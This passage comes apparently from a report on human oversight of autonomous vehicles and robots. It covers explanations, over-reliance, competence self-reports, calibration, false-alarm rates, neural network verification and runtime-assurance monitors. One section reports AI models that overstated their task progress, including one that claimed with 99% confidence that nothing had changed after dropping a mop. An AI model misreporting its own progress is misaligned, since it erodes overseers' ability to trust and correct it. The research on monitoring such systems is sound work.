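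Giving people a short reason cut their acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two thirds, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a study of this kind. The groups did not differ significantly in how many right suggestions they rejected, so the reason seems to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones rather than just making them reject more. Their ability to tell the two apart (*d′*), calculated from the group averages, rose from about 1.4 to 2.2.

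Adding the age of the information undid most of the gain, and *d′* fell back to about 1.7. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous. An operator who reads that a fog report is an hour old still has to guess whether the fog has cleared, and may find it easier to leave the decision to RoboLeader.

In a second experiment, participants could also see what might happen on the suggested route, and the reasons had little effect. Responses varied more from person to person. People whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency did worse than others when they received reasons, but not when they received none.

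The group that used RoboLeader best trusted it least and rated it least usable. A developer who chose a display based on those survey ratings would have removed the reason or added the time stamp, and either change would have led people to accept more wrong routes.

### Larger studies

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. About 12,700 people took part in its user studies, most of them online and without supervision. In a 2021 review of the programme, David Gunning and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but it was less certain that the explanations improved people's work. They helped only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

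In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published an experiment testing whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. Online workers, helped by an AI system about as accurate as they were, judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance exam. In some cases the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations gave no improvement beyond that from showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

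An explanation that makes operators accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong, can still look helpful in a test. Suppose an operator accepts 80% of a system's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises these figures to 90% and 67%. The operator is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones (*d′* is 0.84 in both cases). But if 80 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations are right, as in clear weather, the number of correct decisions rises from 74 to about 79. In fog, where only 50 are right, it falls from 65 to about 62. Testers who worked only in clear weather would recommend the explanation, even though it leads to worse decisions in fog, when operators most need to be sceptical.

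Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse, presumably because they overruled the AI in the wrong cases. Explanations from the system made no significant difference.

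This last result is an average over many tasks and kinds of explanation, and few of the tasks resembled supervising a vehicle. Wright's first experiment is good evidence that explanations sometimes work, and the average doesn't contradict that. But the average does suggest that designers shouldn't assume adding an explanation will help.

### Can the operator check the reason?

Explanations may help mainly by making the system's answer easier to check, which would account for much of the disagreement. A convoy supervisor who reads "Dense fog ahead" knows which of the commander's messages to look for. Highlighted words in a beer review give the reader little to compare with other information, and the review is as hard to judge as before.

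Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. Showing the AI's reasoning did little to reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, where people could check the answer without it, but explanations that made checking much quicker did reduce over-reliance in hard mazes. People also relied less on bad advice when they stood to earn more by being right, so over-reliance was partly a choice about whether checking was worth the effort.

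The truck's operator makes a similar choice. Working out the better route from maps and traffic reports might take two minutes, while comparing the stated reason, "water on the main road", with the video takes five seconds. An operator with ten seconds to spare only has time to check the video. Without the video link, they would have nothing to check the reason against.

An independent view of the surroundings can therefore be as valuable as a better explanation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes a ship-simulator test in which an operator avoided a collision using radar alone, and then with a camera added. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was safer. One simulator test is weak evidence, but it shows how raw information can change a decision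 without any explanation of the software's reasoning.

*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. This would fit the same account if people can check a description of the scene more easily than an instruction.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

An explanation that operators can check helps only if they check it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to make people think for themselves. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

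These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Much as in Wright's experiment, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the method may be least effective for the operators who most need it.

The approach suits an operator in the loop, who has to approve a plan anyway. It is harder to use with an operator on the loop, because the truck is already driving. The screen could still show a narrow question at the fork, such as whether the main road looks wet, before displaying the truck's estimate. The operator would then have their own judgement to compare with the 60%. None of these studies tested this with a moving vehicle, and the question would have to appear rarely enough that operators did not start answering it automatically.

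### Time and workload

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines an imaginary AI system that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. The example is loosely based on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. If the system recommends a good order but the controller needs too long to understand why, the controller may follow it blindly, or may learn after several such occasions to ignore it. One unclear display could therefore cause both over-reliance and under-reliance. The recommendation might also keep changing as new data arrive, too quickly for the controller to finish reading any version.

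This design analysis had no participants, but it identifies a requirement that testers could measure. Even an accurate explanation fails if controllers need 20 seconds to understand the advice and have only 15 to choose.

Operators of uncrewed ships may face the same problem for whole shifts. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for one person on shore to supervise up to six ships, with about ten minutes an hour for each. They report that operators struggle to monitor even one ship effectively with current displays. They suggest a display that would estimate the operator's workload and adjust the amount and timing of explanation to match. This display is only a proposal so far, and one that changes by itself would give the operator one more thing to predict.

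The timing of an explanation can matter as much as its length. Lyons and colleagues recount an experiment in a virtual building, where a robot led people to a meeting room and later offered to guide them out in an emergency. People who had seen it take wrong turns tended not to follow. An apology or explanation straight after the mistake made no difference, but the same words just before people decided whether to follow restored their trust completely.

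Lyons and colleagues treat this as a lesson about when to explain. It is also a warning that words can restore trust in a robot without making it any better at finding the exit. Designers should have evidence that a system is trustworthy before they time an explanation to restore trust in it.

### Standard warnings

A warning that the system can make mistakes is the easiest thing to display, but it may have little effect. *CRiDiT*, the testbed that compares estimates of a person's trust with estimates of a system's trustworthiness, provides some recent evidence of this. Participants used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance and law, while a hidden observer sometimes planted flaws in the answers. When the testbed's estimates indicated that a participant trusted the chatbot too much, it displayed a fixed message asking them to verify the output carefully. The estimate of the participant's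 trust did not change in 21 of the 26 cases where this message appeared alone.

People also often missed the flaws. Their estimated trust stayed the same after 16 of 25 planted problems. When the chatbot gave further explanation to people who already trusted it too much, their trust rose in three of four cases.

Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust, but mostly because the testbed raised the chatbot's trustworthiness score after each correction. The person's trust fell in only some of these cases.

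The numbers are small and the observer chose when to intervene, so the cause of any change can't be established. The trust estimate also depends mainly on whether people accepted each answer, so it could miss growing doubt that had not yet affected a decision. Still, one would expect this result from a message that is identical every time, because it contains no information about the answer on the screen and people have no reason to read it after the first few times.

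### Better understanding, more trust or better decisions?

Researchers often report these outcomes together, although an explanation can improve one without changing the others. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, published between 2015 and March 2025, and concluded that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. The effect on trust depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, how well the explanation supports the task, and what earlier training has led operators to expect. They cite only three of the studies for this conclusion, so it is less secure than the size of the review suggests. They also report a complaint that most design guidelines in the field are based on opinion rather than experiments.

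The finding is encouraging if it holds. An operator who learns that the truck misreads dark asphalt should trust it less on resurfaced roads, so better understanding should lower trust there. A study that counted higher trust as success would record that drop as a failure.

It is less clear whether better understanding leads to better decisions. In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, the group that received reasons accepted far fewer wrong routes, but did not score significantly higher than the others on comprehension questions. The questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a real difference among 20 people. Or the reasons may have reminded participants to look at the commander's messages without teaching them anything about how RoboLeader chose. The difference matters when the display fails, because operators can then rely only on what they have learned.

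### From students to trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and the systems they used failed far more often than an army would accept. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time and Mercado's planner three times in eight. Operators of a more dependable system may stop reading its explanations, just as they tend to stop watching it closely. Even in a session of a few hours, three participants in the study by Wright and colleagues fell asleep and had to leave.

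Participants also had more time to decide in the laboratory than they would on a road. After they acknowledged a suggestion from RoboLeader, the simulation paused until they decided, which took about eight seconds on average. At 15 metres per second, a real truck would cover 120 metres in that time.

Trained operators know the roads, the mission and the usual mistakes, so they can check an explanation against more than students can. But they may also need the explanation less, as participants in Wright's second experiment seemed to when they could see more of both routes. The student studies are therefore better evidence of how explanations help, such as by giving a reason that operators can check, than of how much they would help in service.

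Studies of working professionals are rarer. In one of the best, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps of the X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance. The biased model's heat maps highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly failed to act on this clue.

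These were qualified people doing their normal kind of work, although on written cases with no patient present. They knew about lungs but were not experts in reading heat maps. A driver with twenty years on supply routes could have the same difficulty with a display that shows which part of a camera image the system used, but quickly spot a problem with one that shows "water on the main road".

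## Can a system tell its operator when not to rely on it?

An operator who reads "water on the main road" still has to judge whether the truck is likely to be wrong. A *competence report* addresses this more directly by displaying the system's own estimate, made before or during a task, of how likely it is to succeed. *Can you do this?* (2020) gives a simple demonstration in which a person asks a small robot about a task and the robot can reply that it doesn't think it can do it.

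DARPA (2019) launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme because autonomous systems could not tell their human partners when a change in weather or lighting affected their performance. DARPA's programme summary, *CAML*, also mentions systems reporting how complete their training is for a given task and which factors may influence their actions. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported that the programme would include demonstrations on military platforms.

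### Simulating the trip

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a method called *factorised machine self-confidence*. Their example is also a delivery truck, in this case one with pursuers. The "self-confidence" consists of up to five calculated scores:

- *Alignment with the user's intent*: did the software translate the operator's order into the right goal?
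- *Model and data validity*: do the truck's map and its assumptions about the road match reality?
- *Solver quality*: did the planner find a good route, or did it run out of computing time?
- *Expected outcome*: if the truck follows the plan, how good are the likely results?
- *Past experience*: how did earlier trips of this kind go?

Separate scores for the expected outcome and the model are useful because the operator should respond differently to a low score on each. If the expected outcome is poor, the operator can choose another road or allow more time. If the model is poor, the operator should also doubt the expected outcome, because the software calculated it from that model.

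To score the expected outcome, the software simulates the task many times. Suppose the supplies must arrive within 25 minutes, and that in 100 simulated trips the truck arrives 5 minutes early 90 times and 30 minutes late 10 times. Its chance of success is 90%. The method also considers how large the successes and failures are. In simplified form:

total minutes early ÷ total minutes late = (90 × 5) ÷ (10 × 30) = 1.5

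If the late trips were only 5 minutes late, the ratio would be 9, although the chance of success would still be 90%. The software converts the ratio to a fixed scale and then to a label, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

The simulation repeats any mistake in the truck's picture of the world. When the truck mistook new asphalt for water, it could have simulated the detour along the quarry track, predicted a safe arrival, and reported very good confidence. That report would have been correct, but the operator would not have learned that the detour was unnecessary.

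### Checking for surprises

A report made before departure can also go out of date. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) had a robot continually compare its observations with its simulations' predictions. Their *surprise index* is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the simulations predict that the truck will have covered 5 kilometres after ten minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 kilometres. If it has covered only 4.6, it is two standard deviations behind and the index is about 0.05. When the index falls below a chosen threshold, the software reruns the simulations and updates the report.

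In simulated tests, the index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model included a patch of difficult ground, 0.16 when the patch was missing from the model, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. Each check took 0.003 seconds, but rerunning the simulations took 46 seconds, in which a truck travelling at 15 metres per second would cover almost 700 metres. A more sensitive threshold kept the reports more accurate but used more computing time.

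The software can also compare the present scene with its training data. For example, it can convert each camera image into a list of numbers and measure its distance from the most similar training image. A large distance means that the scene is unfamiliar, so this check can warn the operator before anything has gone wrong. But familiarity is an imperfect guide to safety. The check might warn about the truck's first snowfall even if the truck can handle it, and might give no warning about the new asphalt because it resembles the wet roads in the training images.

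### Does 90% mean 90%?

A system is *calibrated* if its reported probabilities match how often things happen. Among all the trips for which the truck reports 90% confidence, 90% should succeed. In general, for every reported confidence *q*:

P(success | reported confidence = *q*) = *q*

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain when it rains on only 70% of such days. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way.

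To measure the mismatch, engineers group reports by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of reports in group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose the truck reports 99% confidence on 900 trips and succeeds on 95% of them, then reports 60% confidence on another 100 trips and succeeds on 60% of them. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points.

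Confidence reports can have a low ECE and still be useless. A truck that fails once in 1,000 trips could report 100% confidence every time and have an ECE of only 0.1 percentage points, yet it would never warn anybody. Operators also need the confidence to be lower on the trips that fail, which Lee and See call resolution.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties in eight current AI models that controlled a character in simulated rooms. Each model attempted 100 tasks and kept reporting its progress, its expected result and its confidence. Sometimes the experimenters made an action fail or undid earlier progress. All eight models were generally overconfident, and late in the tasks they overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. One model picked up a mop, then dropped it and reported with 99% confidence that nothing relevant had changed.

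Confidence still tended to be higher for correct reports than for incorrect ones, although the gap varied greatly between models. Yang and colleagues also reduced every model's calibration error by adjusting its confidence scores to match past results. For one kind of report from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the adjustment reduced the error to 0.03 percentage points by giving every report nearly the same confidence. The original scores had barely distinguished correct reports from incorrect ones, and the adjustment couldn't change that.

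### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a warning threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a simple version for robots. For the truck, engineers could apply it like this:

1. Record 99 successful trips and give each a score for its most unusual moment.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.
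3. On a new trip, warn the operator if the score rises above the threshold.

If the new trip is successful and of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This is true even if the score is a poor guide to danger, but the monitor will then miss many failures.

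*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) limits missed failures instead. The system stores situations that a person has marked as errors and warns when the robot comes close enough to one of them. Its formula requires at least 19 stored examples to guarantee that the system misses no more than 5% of errors. A truck that fails once in 1,000 trips would take about 19,000 trips to supply them. A stricter limit on misses can also cause more false alarms, because the system has to warn at greater distances from known errors.

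Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. That assumption fails when the army sends the truck to a new region, when developers update its software, or when an enemy learns what confuses its cameras, which is also when the operator most needs a warning. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average. If fog causes 5% of all failures, a monitor guaranteed to miss no more than 5% of failures could miss every one caused by fog and still meet the guarantee.

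*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much false-alarm rates can change. The researchers used recorded runs of simulated robot arms to set each monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. One simple monitor gave about 7% on new runs. Another, which had learned to predict failures from the robot software's internal activity, averaged 26.5% on tasks left out of its training. These thresholds had no formal conformal guarantee, but they relied on the same assumption.

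### What operators do with competence reports

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) asked 155 people online to guide a simulated robot past craters. Participants could drive it themselves, let it drive or abort the mission. They lost five bonus points for a failure, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each move they made themselves. On some missions the robot first ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence, while on others it reported nothing.

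Participants who received these reports failed significantly less often. They drove more themselves when the robot reported low confidence and left more to the robot when it reported high confidence. They also aborted more missions, so some missions that would have failed may have been aborted instead. Their trust in the robot did not increase significantly.

Some participants received randomly chosen reports, and they tended to follow those too. People may therefore over-rely on a competence report just as they over-rely on the machine, especially if they have no other way to judge the mission.

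In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the self-assessment but kept accuracy the same. Staff at HRL Laboratories, a US research company, worked with two image classifiers that were each right 80% of the time. One used the probability it gave its own answer as its confidence. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the answer was right. Both asked for help when their confidence was low, and participants could step in whether or not the classifier asked.

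| Average over 50 images, first group of eight people | Ordinary confidence | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times people took over unnecessarily | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Each classifier made about ten errors in 50 images, so people stopped about half of the errors with the first classifier and three quarters with the second. A second group of eight gave similar results. The participants were engineers and scientists familiar with AI, and they could see each image. An operator whose video link has failed would have much less information. Warmsley and colleagues note that no known method guarantees an accurate self-assessment, particularly in new situations.

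Operators don't always take a probability at face value. Nizri and colleagues gave people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, then ran a similar test with loans. Calibrating the forecasts did little by itself to make people's decisions follow them more closely. Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers also corrected for people's tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, for example by displaying 90% when the true figure was 80%, though reported trust did not differ. The study measured how closely people followed the forecasts, not whether they chose well, and regular users might eventually learn that a displayed 90% means 80%.

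People also seem to want evidence behind the estimate. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and showed them results from real tests of household robots. Participants wanted both the robot's estimate for the new task and its actual results on similar ones. They also valued descriptions of how it might fail. For example, a user who is told that a robot is 80% likely to succeed but may drop the vase knows which failure to guard against. The estimates were real test results that the researchers presented as predictions, so they were probably more accurate than a robot's own estimates would be.

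### Why most warnings are false

The truck's hazard alarm gave about ten false alarms for each real one because hazards are rare, and a monitor that predicts failures has the same problem. Suppose the truck fails in one task in 1,000, and the monitor warns the operator before 95% of failures but also before 5% of successful tasks. In 100,000 tasks it will give 95 true warnings and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.9% of its warnings will be true. In general:

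share of warnings that are true = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the failure rate, *h* the share of failures caught and *f* the false-alarm rate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) described the same problem with collision warnings in cars.

If the truck does 20 tasks a day, its operator will see about one warning a day and a true one about every seven or eight weeks. After a month of false alarms, many operators would respond more slowly or stop responding. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* describes how three fishermen drowned off Scotland in April 2016 when their boat flooded. The crew had switched off the flood alarm because false alarms kept waking them.

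False-alarm rates don't always affect how often people follow warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) found that participants ignored warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not. It also cites driving studies in which people followed warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

An operator who ignores the truck's warnings loses useful information. The chance of failure is one in 1,000 overall, but about one in 54 when there is a warning and about one in 19,000 when there isn't. If the operator can check each warning with a five-second look at the video, finding one real failure takes about four and a half minutes. If every warning stops the truck for ten minutes, finding one real failure means almost nine hours of delay.

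### Thresholds and graded warnings

Raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more failures. The table assumes that the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, and that its ability to tell them apart (*d′*) stays the same.

| False-alarm rate | Failures caught, out of 100 | Warnings in 100,000 tasks | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
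| 5% | 95 | 5,090 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 1,082 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 158 | 37% |

An operator would probably take the last monitor's warnings much more seriously, but that monitor misses 42 failures instead of 5. Designers of safety alarms usually choose a low threshold to miss as few dangerous events as possible, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*.

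A graded warning uses more than one threshold. The truck could show a red warning for the 158 highest scores and an amber one for the other 4,932 in the top row. About 37% of the red warnings would be true, compared with fewer than 1% of the amber ones. The operator could stop the truck for a red warning and glance at the video for an amber one.

Experiments disagree about how much it helps operators when an alarm has more than two levels to show how likely a problem is. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, found that people made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with an on-off alarm, and fewest with four. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from three levels over two when student pilots watched for nearby aircraft while doing a flying task.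 The pilots followed warnings less often as false alarms increased, but Wickens and Colcombe still thought it was worse for a system to miss conflicts than to give false alarms.

Designers can also adapt warnings to the conditions. If the truck fails in one foggy task in 20, half of the same monitor's warnings in fog will be correct, so operators could treat them as urgent. Hospitals can similarly set alarm thresholds to suit a patient's condition. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, a study with 30 participants, carers responded to a larger share of alarms when thresholds were set this way, because there were fewer alarms.

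### Is a warning worth acting on?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues went back to saved moments in each simulated run and tried different responses. They then compared the time saved by stopping an attempt that would fail with the loss from interrupting one that would succeed. They treated resetting the robot as equivalent to ten ordinary attempts.

In the main tests, the robots failed in 11% to 14% of attempts. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would lose more time to unnecessary resets than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. With the same time lost per failure and per reset, but a failure rate of one in 1,000, the limit would be about 0.02%. Every failure in these tests was an attempt that ran out of time, so catching one early would save only a few seconds. Preventing a truck crash is worth far more, so a truck's limit could be much higher.

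A warning is also more useful when there is an effective way to respond to it. One robot failed 66 times. In 14 of those runs, it would probably have succeeded if it had simply tried again to finish from the right moment. The number rose to 33 if it first paused, let go of the object when necessary and moved its arm back. Using this manoeuvre instead of a full reset made false alarms much less harmful, but no real monitor in the main tests clearly did better than ignoring every alarm. Resetting was worthwhile in some tests with robots that the researchers had deliberately made worse, and it helped most with one that failed about a third of the time.

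## Can proofs and runtime monitors replace the operator's understanding?

After a warning, the operator still has to respond. Engineers can instead build in a mechanism that responds automatically, or prove before deployment that the machine will never take certain dangerous actions. If these methods covered every dangerous action, the supply truck's operator might not need to understand the truck at all.

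### The case for an operator who doesn't understand

Operators need to understand a machine mainly so that they can catch its dangerous mistakes. If the design makes those mistakes impossible, the operator has none to catch. The truck might still take a pointless detour past the quarry, but that would waste eight minutes without endangering anyone. Relying on the operator also works poorly, because people are bad at monitoring dependable machines, explanations help only sometimes, and most warnings about rare failures are false.

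Understanding also goes out of date. An operator who has learned that the truck confuses ditches with tracks may be wrong after the next software update, whereas a barrier around the software can stay the same. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking such a barrier does not get harder as the software behind it grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when the software changes.

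The Department of Defense observes that when designers remove human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Someone who thinks proofs and runtime monitors can replace the operator's understanding would welcome this shift, because designers have months to work out what an operator would have to judge in seconds.

The reasoning is sound if engineers can rule out the dangerous actions, so it matters how much they have ruled out so far.

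### What a proof covers

In *formal verification*, engineers write a mathematical model of the system and a property they want it to have, such as "the truck never exceeds 15 metres per second near the base". They then prove that the property holds for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried.

Take a very small neural network that sets the truck's speed from the distance to the nearest obstacle, scaled so that the input *x* lies between 0 and 1. It has one neuron, *h*, which outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

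*h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)
speed = 5 + 10*h*

As *x* runs from 0 to 1, 2*x* − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so *h* lies between 0 and 1 and the speed between 5 and 15. These few steps prove the speed limits for infinitely many distances.

The method gets harder when neurons interact. Suppose a second neuron is identical to the first and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always zero, but knowing only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. A verification program deals with this by splitting the problem into cases according to which neurons are at zero. Two neurons have at most four combinations, but 300 neurons can have 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools eliminate huge numbers of combinations at once.

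### From ACAS Xu to neural cars

Researchers developed many of these tools on ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design used a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a method for proving properties of these networks, for example that a network won't output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

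Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still used them as a benchmark, with 186 combinations of network and property. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

Some properties fail for some inputs. One response is to put upper and lower bounds on the probability that the network breaks the property, as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does for ACAS Xu. The bounds depend on how often each kind of encounter is assumed to occur, and testers of autonomous systems seldom know the true frequencies. Another response is to correct the network. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the software first checks whether the situation is in a stored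 list of exceptions. If it is, the software uses the original table's answer, and otherwise it uses the network's. The combination matches the table exactly, so it is only as safe as the table.

To prove that two aircraft will miss each other, engineers have to analyze both the network's answers and the aircraft's motion, which depends on the network's earlier answers. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, explains that tools that analyze a network and its surroundings together can usually do so only over a limited period. At each step, the tools calculate a region that must contain the system's next state, and the approximation errors accumulate until the region is too large to be useful.

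Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, avoid the time limit with a proof by induction. Their introductory example is a car at distance *p* from a wall, whose controller picks a velocity *v* at least once every *T* seconds. The controller may choose only velocities for which

*p* + *Tv* > 0

If the car is 10 metres from the wall and the controller runs every second, the car may approach at any speed below 10 metres per second. It will not have reached the wall when the controller next runs, and the same rule then applies. If each step preserves safety, the car stays safe for as long as it drives.

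They then proved the same kind of result for a car following another in a single lane. The following car will never hit the one in front, however long the trip, if its controller chooses only accelerations that pass a similar test. The proof assumes a minimum braking force, a maximum reaction time and a starting position from which a crash is avoidable.

But Prebet and colleagues found that a trained network broke the rule. The check took 3.6 hours and produced 538 crashes in the simulator's default traffic. A second, improved network also failed.

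Prebet and colleagues also found a problem with the simulator. Under the written specification, "brake" always slowed a moving car, but in the simulator's default setting it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. A proof based on the specification would have been correct but would not have applied to the simulated car. They had to train their own network with different settings before they could apply the proof.

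Engineers sometimes can't state the property they care about in a form that verification tools accept. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) concerns a small drone, modelled on a gliding seed, that should settle onto a target path and stay there. One tool could not handle unlimited time and another could not handle the equations of flight, so the researchers checked two simpler properties, one that left out the drone's overall motion and one that covered only a limited period.

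Engineers can also prove that ordinary software has certain properties, such as never crashing with a memory error. Such proofs could make the truck's software more dependable, but they don't help when the camera software misclassifies asphalt as water.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

*Runtime assurance* avoids proving anything about the network. Engineers put a small, checkable mechanism between the main controller and the brakes and steering, and the mechanism works through the same steps many times a second:

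1. The main controller, which nobody has verified, proposes an action, such as keeping the truck at its present speed.
2. A monitor calculates whether a simple fallback, such as full braking, could still keep the truck safe after that action.
3. If it could, the monitor passes the action on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the monitor switches to the fallback immediately.
5. The main controller regains control once the truck is safe again, or once it meets some stricter condition for release.

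The argument for safety is the same induction as before. The truck starts in a position where the fallback would work, and the monitor accepts an action only if the fallback would still work afterward. The main controller could be a neural network, a conventional planner or a person.

The monitor therefore has to act well before anything bad happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. They call the positions from which the fallback still works the *safe set*. Engineers can calculate this set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback from the vehicle's current position. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but long predictions become unreliable.

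Monitors also differ in how much they interfere. Some switch entirely to the fallback, while others make the smallest change that keeps the vehicle safe, or choose the network's next-best action that passes the test. The fallback depends on the vehicle. A truck can usually stop, but an aeroplane can't, so it might circle in clear airspace.

### Fifty metres or ninety

Suppose the truck is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake. Half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take effect. With delay *t* and deceleration *b*, the distance the truck needs is:

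stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*b*

On a dry road the brakes give 5 metres per second squared, so the truck needs 20 × 0.5 + 400 ÷ 10 = 50 metres. If ice halves the braking, it needs 10 + 400 ÷ 5 = 90 metres. The result then depends on both the real road and the road the engineers assumed:

| Braking the monitor assumes | Actual braking | Monitor switches at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 50 m | Truck stops just in time |
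| 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 50 m | Truck hits the obstacle at 14 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | Truck stops just in time |
| 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 90 m | Truck stops 40 m short |

In the second row, the code contains no error and the proof is valid, but the proof doesn't apply to a road with so little grip. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model does not hold when the real system differs significantly from the model.

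The 50-metre figure is correct only if the truck holds its speed during the delay. If the main controller proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the truck covers 10.25 metres in the half second and reaches 21 metres per second, so it needs 54 metres in total. The monitor therefore has to test each proposed action and can't use one fixed distance.

Engineers could assume ice all year round, but the truck would then brake for obstacles even when it had plenty of room to respond in other ways. It would also need a longer detection range. If its detector is guaranteed to find people only within 60 metres, no monitor can make 20 metres per second safe on ice, and the truck would have to slow to about 16 metres per second.

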